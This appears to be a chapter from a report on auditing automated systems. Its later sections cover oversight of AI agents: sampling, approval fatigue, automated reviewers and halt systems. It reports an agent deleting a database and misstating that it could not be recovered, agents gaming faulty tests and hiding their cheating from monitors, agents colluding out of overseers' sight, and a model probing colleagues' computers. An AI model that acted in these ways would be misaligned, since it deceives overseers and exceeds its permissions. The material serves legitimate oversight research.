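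An *automatic halt* stops the system when such a signal appears, without waiting for a person. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and software removes matching posts. One bank wrongly included a cartoon criticising Colombian police violence. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board. A simple rule could have paused the removals after about ten appeals, because ten successes in a row would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tries, even if reviewers normally granted half of all appeals.

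Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals, until someone has reviewed them again. Because it depends on successful appeals, a flood of baseless complaints should not trigger it. Some teams had not yet adopted the feature. Meta also declined to publish error rates for the image banks, arguing that they could be misleading out of context.

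These safeguards can fail too. Discord, a chat platform, compares uploaded pictures with known harmful material and is supposed to pause a user's uploads while a person reviews any match. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) reports that a bug in 2026 turned the pause into a ban, which remained even after reviewers had cleared the user. The bug affected about 8,200 accounts from May onwards and another 200 over one weekend in July. Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026) describes a user who reported being permanently suspended for child abuse material after posting a screenshot from the game Minecraft.

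Discord acted after that weekend because public complaints about chessboards and other grids had drawn attention to the bans, which were coming no faster than in earlier weeks. Its reviewers had been deciding correctly all along, so an audit of their decisions would have found nothing wrong. A daily count of users who were still banned after reviewers had cleared them, which should always be zero, would have exposed the bug in May. Discord says it has restored every account, but Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) reports that users added a note to the company's post disputing this.

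### What suits each field

A laser weeder can finish the hypothetical field in about an hour and a half, so a daily check comes too late, and nobody can undo a shot. The best protection is to treat a test strip and inspect it before continuing. If the machine mistakes a fifth of an unfamiliar lettuce variety for weeds, a strip with 100 lettuces will show about 20 burnt ones, whereas treating the whole field would destroy 40,000 of its 200,000 crop plants. For a laser, inspecting the strip takes perhaps an hour. With a herbicide, the damage may take days to appear, and by then the weeds may be too big to control. The machine could also stop automatically if it began firing unusually often along the crop rows.

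Holding periods are a bad choice for most posts. If the moderation system waited an hour before each removal, at its normal error rate it would leave 299,700 violating posts up for an extra hour for every 300 permitted ones the delay could protect. Some of the violating posts would be threats or instructions for violence, which can cause harm within the hour. Platforms should therefore hide dangerous posts immediately, keep copies, and reserve the holding period for steps such as permanently deleting an account. An automatic halt should also pause only the faulty rule or image, because stopping the whole system would leave 5,000 posts a minute in place.

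In triage, a hospital can hold results for a day or two before telling patients, which does little harm and gives clinicians time to review doubtful cases. Halting the system does more harm. If DERM were discharging 195,000 patients a year, suspending it for two weeks would send about 7,500 more people to dermatologists, and patients with cancer would wait longer to be seen.

Hospitals can also recall patients if they recorded which software version discharged each one. UKHSA texted the people whose swabs had gone to Wolverhampton, but many of those infected had probably recovered by then and could already have passed the virus on. A recall after a few weeks would help more with skin cancer, because doctors could still treat most of the missed patients.

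## Overseeing AI agents that act faster than people can review

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language. A language model turns the goal into a plan, uses the tools to carry it out, and changes the plan as results come in. Unlike a laser weeder, which makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, an agent may read a file, edit a spreadsheet, email a customer and pay an invoice within a minute.

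People can undo most of these actions, but not all. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies making payments, sending messages, and deleting or overwriting data as irreversible. Publishing code belongs in this category too, because other people may copy and run it before its owner can withdraw it.

Preparation can make some of these actions reversible. For example, an operator with a recent backup can restore most of a deleted database. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, notes that agents have mistakenly deleted live databases. In a widely reported case in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin said that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. According to the agent's messages, the data was beyond recovery, but Lemkin managed to restore it. Operators should test their backups in advance and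 not rely on an agent's account of the damage.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, examined 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Some only read or analyse data. Others, which Stein calls action tools, change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of all tool use.

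That figure is based on downloads, because Stein could not observe how often agents used each tool. A tool downloaded once might run a million times or never. Software development accounts for 90% of the downloads, so the figure is little guide to agents in, say, hospitals. The direction of the change is still clear, and most of it comes from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools make auditing harder because a mouse click in a browser could open a news page or confirm a purchase, whereas a log entry from a payment tool identifies a payment.

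Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls*, meaning single uses of a tool, from customers' software that runs on its models. Claude classified each call. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

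These percentages are rough. Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%. Anthropic also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and long programming jobs with thousands of small file edits make up a large part of the sample. An agent that handles refunds would have a much higher share of irreversible actions. Even at 0.8%, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day would have 800 irreversible ones a day, or about 290,000 a year.

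Anthropic also found that people were less involved in harder tasks, with some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and Anthropic suggests that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also bring them harder tasks.

### What carries over

An agent needs a much longer decision record than a weeder does. The record has to cover the user's goal, the plan, every tool call with its result, and the state of whatever the agent was about to change. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes a test of Magentic-One, a team of five agents. Researchers asked it which two cities where US presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages,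 and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a reviewer would need about half an hour to read it, and 500 such logs would take about 250 hours.

Checking only the final answer is quicker, but it can miss a serious mistake. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analysis. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance whether a right answer reached by a wrong method counts as an error, and it should if the agent will repeat the analysis on other flies.

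Random sampling works for agents as it does for moderation systems, but choosing what to sample is harder. Looking up a customer list and sending an email are each harmless, but emailing the list to a stranger is not. A reviewer who sees one tool call at a time would approve both steps. Anthropic had this problem in its study because it had no reliable way to link its customers' separate calls into one piece of work. A company that runs its own agents can usually link them, so it should sample whole tasks as well as single actions.

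An operator can also set an error budget for agents, such as a maximum share of wrongful payments, and test it against admitted mistakes, as Agarwal and colleagues do with appeals. The operator could count refunds, restored files and retracted messages where it accepts that the agent was at fault. Interruptions are a poor substitute because people stop agents for many reasons. When Anthropic examined why people interrupted its coding agent, Claude Code, 32% of the interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they had received enough help.

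Many of an agent's irreversible actions can go through a holding period before they become final. An email can wait ten minutes in an outbox, a payment can wait overnight, and a deleted file can stay in a recycle bin for a month. But if the agent's next step depends on the result, the agent has to stop or carry on as if the action had taken effect. Cancelling a held payment may then mean undoing everything the agent did afterwards.

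### Four assumptions that weaken

The earlier methods assume that the actions in a slice are of one kind, but an agent's actions rarely are. Suppose a company's agents make 99,000 file edits and 1,000 payments a day, and get 0.1% of the edits and 5% of the payments wrong. The overall error rate is 0.15%. If the payment error rate doubled, the overall rate would rise only to 0.20%, which few people would notice. The company should treat payments as a separate slice. It may also need to divide payments further, because a payment to a regular supplier and a payment to a new account in another country carry different risks.

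Harm is even more concentrated than errors. If a wrong edit costs $5 to repair and a wrong payment costs $2,000, the 99 wrong edits cost $495 a day and the 50 wrong payments cost $100,000. Payments are 1% of the actions and cause more than 99% of the harm, but a random sample of 500 actions would include only about five payments. Harm is also concentrated in moderation, though to a lesser degree, because wrongly deleting an account does more harm than wrongly removing a comment.

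Errors also spread from agent to agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. Agents cheated if they wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. They could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

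Under these conditions, repeated checks of the same team add little information after the first. If errors within a team had a correlation of 0.5, ten checks of one team would give less information than two independent checks because of the design effect. An auditor should spread checks over many teams and, after finding cheating, also examine the work of every agent that could have seen it.

Cheating can spread among agents even when a reviewer catches it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected. An operator should keep rejected work out of the files that other agents read. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one test, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after two warnings. Warnings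 were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat.

The results come from programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also differ greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. An operator therefore has to estimate a correlation from its own agents' work instead of taking one from Vaid's figures.

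Finally, an agent can read about how its work will be inspected and change what it does, whereas a weeder works the same way whether or not anyone will inspect the row. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after reading one sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents in teams who did not get that sentence and had no earlier work to read, four of 68 cheated. The sentence didn't change the task, only what the agents knew about how it would be judged. Vaid also cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised agents in training whenever a monitor detected cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

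Neither experiment measured how deployed agents respond when they expect an audit, so the size of this effect is unknown. An auditor can easily guard against it by sampling ordinary work after the agent has finished and leaving the audit out of the agent's instructions. If agents make fewer errors on announced checks than on unannounced ones, only the error rate from unannounced checks reflects their usual work.

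### Spending 500 reviews on 100,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, and its staff can review 500. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, 800 of the actions would be irreversible, more than the staff can review. The company therefore has to decide which of the 800 could do serious harm. It might choose payments above a set amount, deletions without a backup, published code, and messages to large numbers of people. If these come to 300 a day, reviewers can check them all before they take effect and use the other 200 reviews on a random sample of the remaining 99,700 actions.

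The table compares this split with a purely random sample. We assume that 1% of the high-stakes actions (three a day) and 0.5% of the rest (about 500 a day) are wrongful.

| | 500 reviews at random | 300 high-stakes reviews and 200 at random |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions reviewed each day | 1 or 2 | 300 |
| Wrongful high-stakes actions that reach a reviewer | One every 67 days | Three a day |
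| Checks of the other actions in 30 days | About 15,000 | 6,000 |
| 95% interval for the other actions' error rate after 30 days | 0.40% to 0.63% | 0.35% to 0.71% |

The split makes the estimate for ordinary actions somewhat less precise, but it means that a person who could stop a mistake reviews every high-stakes action. This tradeoff is worthwhile for almost any company. Reviewers should report the two error rates separately, because a simple average of all 500 reviews would give the high-stakes actions far too much weight.

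If the agents' work doubled, the number of high-stakes actions to review would also double, to 600 a day, but the same 200 random checks would measure the error rate of the rest just as well.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that the company would be taking a risk if it dropped the random checks to spend more time reviewing high-stakes actions. OpenAI says it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Agents that later took part in a hack of another company, Hugging Face, had collaborated for months through a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring.

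Random checks find common problems outside the high-stakes group much more easily than rare ones. Suppose the company's software wrongly sorts ten high-stakes actions a day into the ordinary group, for instance because the agent paid through a browser instead of the payment tool. The 200 random checks would include one of these about every 50 days. The company could catch them more often by drawing half of the 200 from the 500 irreversible actions it considered less serious, where such mistakes are likely to be more common, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should also compare the agents' logs with outside records such as bank statements, which list every payment however the agent made it.

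### Should a person approve every step?

Having a person approve each action can prevent irreversible mistakes that an audit would only discover afterward. The person may also know something the agent does not, such as that a customer has just died. OpenAI relied on this argument when it launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025. Passi and Singh quote its assurance that users are "always in control" because the agent asks permission before consequential actions.

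Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action, though when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, the oversight must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

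Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Evidence from coding agents suggests that awareness will not be enough. Until 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

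A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 3% of commands were bad and users refused exactly those, a 97% approval rate would be ideal. Measuring how well people review requires giving them commands they should refuse. Anthropic did this, and the blog Hyrax reports the results. People blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. In the invented company, reviewers who caught 13.6% of the wrongful high-stakes actions would stop about one every two and a half days and let six or seven others through in that time.

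People reject more proposals in some settings. Clinicians who gave DERM's proposed discharges a second read overturned more than a third of them. They had up to 48 hours and a defined medical question, whereas a programmer sees request after request while trying to finish something else. Claude Code's users also reject more when they have something substantial to judge. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the agent's plans, which lay out a whole piece of work before it starts. Many of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Requiring approval for a plan and a short list of irreversible steps is therefore likely to give more protection than requiring it for every action.

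Anthropic argues against laws that would require approval of every action an agent takes. It found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving steps to watching and stepping in when necessary.

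That reading is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks. Interruptions may also come too late, and the figures do not include how many harmful actions either group let through. Anthropic also sells the agent and gains when it works longer without stopping. Its conclusion about compulsory approval is still sound, because the test with dangerous commands shows that approval can fail most of the time even when a person looks at every request.

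Passi and Singh also think having a person in the loop is not enough, but they worry more about who takes the blame. They argue that people can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. If a company gives its staff a pause button without the time or information to judge when to press it, they become what the report calls "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

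The report therefore puts much of the responsibility on the companies that build and deploy agents. Builders should make it easier to trace a result to the steps that produced it, and should add points where work stops for inspection. Deployers should guarantee access to records after an incident, allow independent review, and give overseers enough time and authority. The evidence comes from fieldwork and individual cases, so it shows how oversight fails but not how often. It fits well with Anthropic's figures on people who could refuse a command and usually didn't.

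One of the report's examples shows a good warning signal. An agent had to work out from video when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs instead of reading the agent's log. These legs should move in opposite phase as the fly walks, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. The check takes seconds, though it would miss subtler faults, such as labels that are all one video frame late.

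Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and campaign groups, wants software to do most of the monitoring of AI agents. It uses the term *real-time failure detection* for automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anything unusual, and then halts the agent or calls a person. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on how serious its mistakes could be, whether anyone could reverse them, and how much freedom it has. An agent that summarises documents needs little, while one that chooses its own tools and moves money needs a lot. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring could cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted system could send people too many alerts or miss the failures that matter.

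### Automated reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated reviewer, *auto mode*, the default in several versions of Claude Code. The reviewer decides which commands can run without a person's approval. According to Hyrax, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions grew longer. Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested.

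For this task, the evidence favours the software by a wide margin. Allowing for chance, it detects between about 87% and 91% of dangerous commands like those in the test. This is its sensitivity, and an operator also needs to know its false-alarm rate, which is how often it blocks harmless actions. Suppose 100 of the company's 100,000 daily actions are dangerous, and the software catches 89 of them while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the others. It would block about 590 actions a day, of which only 15% were dangerous. If a person had to look at each one, the blocked actions would exceed the budget of 500 reviews. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the software would block about 190 actions a day, which the staff could manage.

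The 11 dangerous actions that get through each day are much harder to find because they are among more than 99,000 approved actions. Even if the company used all 500 reviews on a random sample of approvals, it would find one only about every 18 days. This is the elusion test again, with the same weakness when misses are rare. The random sample is still necessary because it is the only check that might reveal a kind of danger nobody had thought of.

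Planted cases can measure the misses faster. The company could send dangerous commands through a copy of the system that can't harm anything, and count how many the reviewer blocks. About 420 commands would be enough to measure an 89% detection rate to within three percentage points. As with human reviewers, the planted cases have to be as hard as the real ones, and the company should repeat the test whenever it updates the agent or the reviewer. It should also keep the cases out of the reviewer's training data, or a good score might mean only that the reviewer had already seen them.

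Monitoring systems can also be tested on real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had taken actions its developers did not want, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. Replays use real cases, but they cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already found. The result also depends on how OpenAI defines severity. In one "low-severity" miss, the model explored other computers on the company's network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. Another judge might have called that serious. The miss rate in the chest X-ray trial similarly depended on what the experts considered clinically significant.

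Auditors should not assume that a good result on one task carries over to another. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but the automated judge in *Catching One in Five* missed most of the defects in agents' conversations. An automated reviewer may also share the agent's blind spots if both run on similar models, so its agreement with the agent is weak evidence that an action was right. The reviewer should judge the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has acknowledged that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

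The 20% in that title is the cost of OpenAI's new monitoring. It is well below the doubling that Partnership on AI thought possible, but still a large expense for a company with many agents. An operator could spend less by monitoring every irreversible action and only a random sample of the rest.

### Teams that check less

Many companies now divide work among several agents. In several tests, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of agents caught fewer mistakes than a single agent. In one test, agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and which to discharge. The agents were instructed to make software that would catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

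It was impossible to meet both the safety and savings goals, so the agents had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 would already cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which one agent managed eight programmers, all running on the same model.

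With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, missing about 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and no more than about five with the two weakest. In a separate test on recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on another task.

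The teams did worse largely because nobody took responsibility for the whole. Each agent worked on its own part, and teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Adjusting for whether anyone had tested the software, discovered the harm and tried to fix it reduced the difference to four points, too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence is correlational, and an AI model labelled the behaviour from the transcripts. In the news test, the same behaviour explained less of the gap.

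Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, let it change any part of the system, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. In the sepsis test, a team with these changes scored about 32 points higher than an ordinary team. All five models came from Anthropic, which also supported the research, so teams built on other companies' models might respond differently.

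An auditor can make the same mistake as these teams by checking each agent's part separately. Every part may pass while the finished system discharges patients with sepsis. At least some reviews should cover the combined result.

### Stopping an agent

Once someone has noticed a fault, the remaining harm depends on how quickly they can stop the agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of protection that begin with isolated environments during research and continue with monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from the same month, describes a central system that tracks all the work its models do on the company's research computers and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If this system fails, the models stop too, which is the right default when their actions may be irreversible.

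At 100,000 actions a day, the invented company's agents would take about 40 more actions in the 35 seconds between someone deciding to intervene and the agents stopping. If the fault went unnoticed for an hour, they would take about 4,200 actions before anyone decided to intervene. With a halt this fast, the company would gain much more from noticing faults sooner than from making the halt faster.

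Stopping an agent suddenly can also do damage, for example by leaving a database half moved. Operators should practise stopping agents on a test system and make sure the log survives, so that they can find out what the agent had finished. OpenAI built Control Room for its own research, so a company that uses agents elsewhere needs its own way to stop them. The company could revoke the passwords and payment permissions that its agents rely on, and measure in advance how long that takes.
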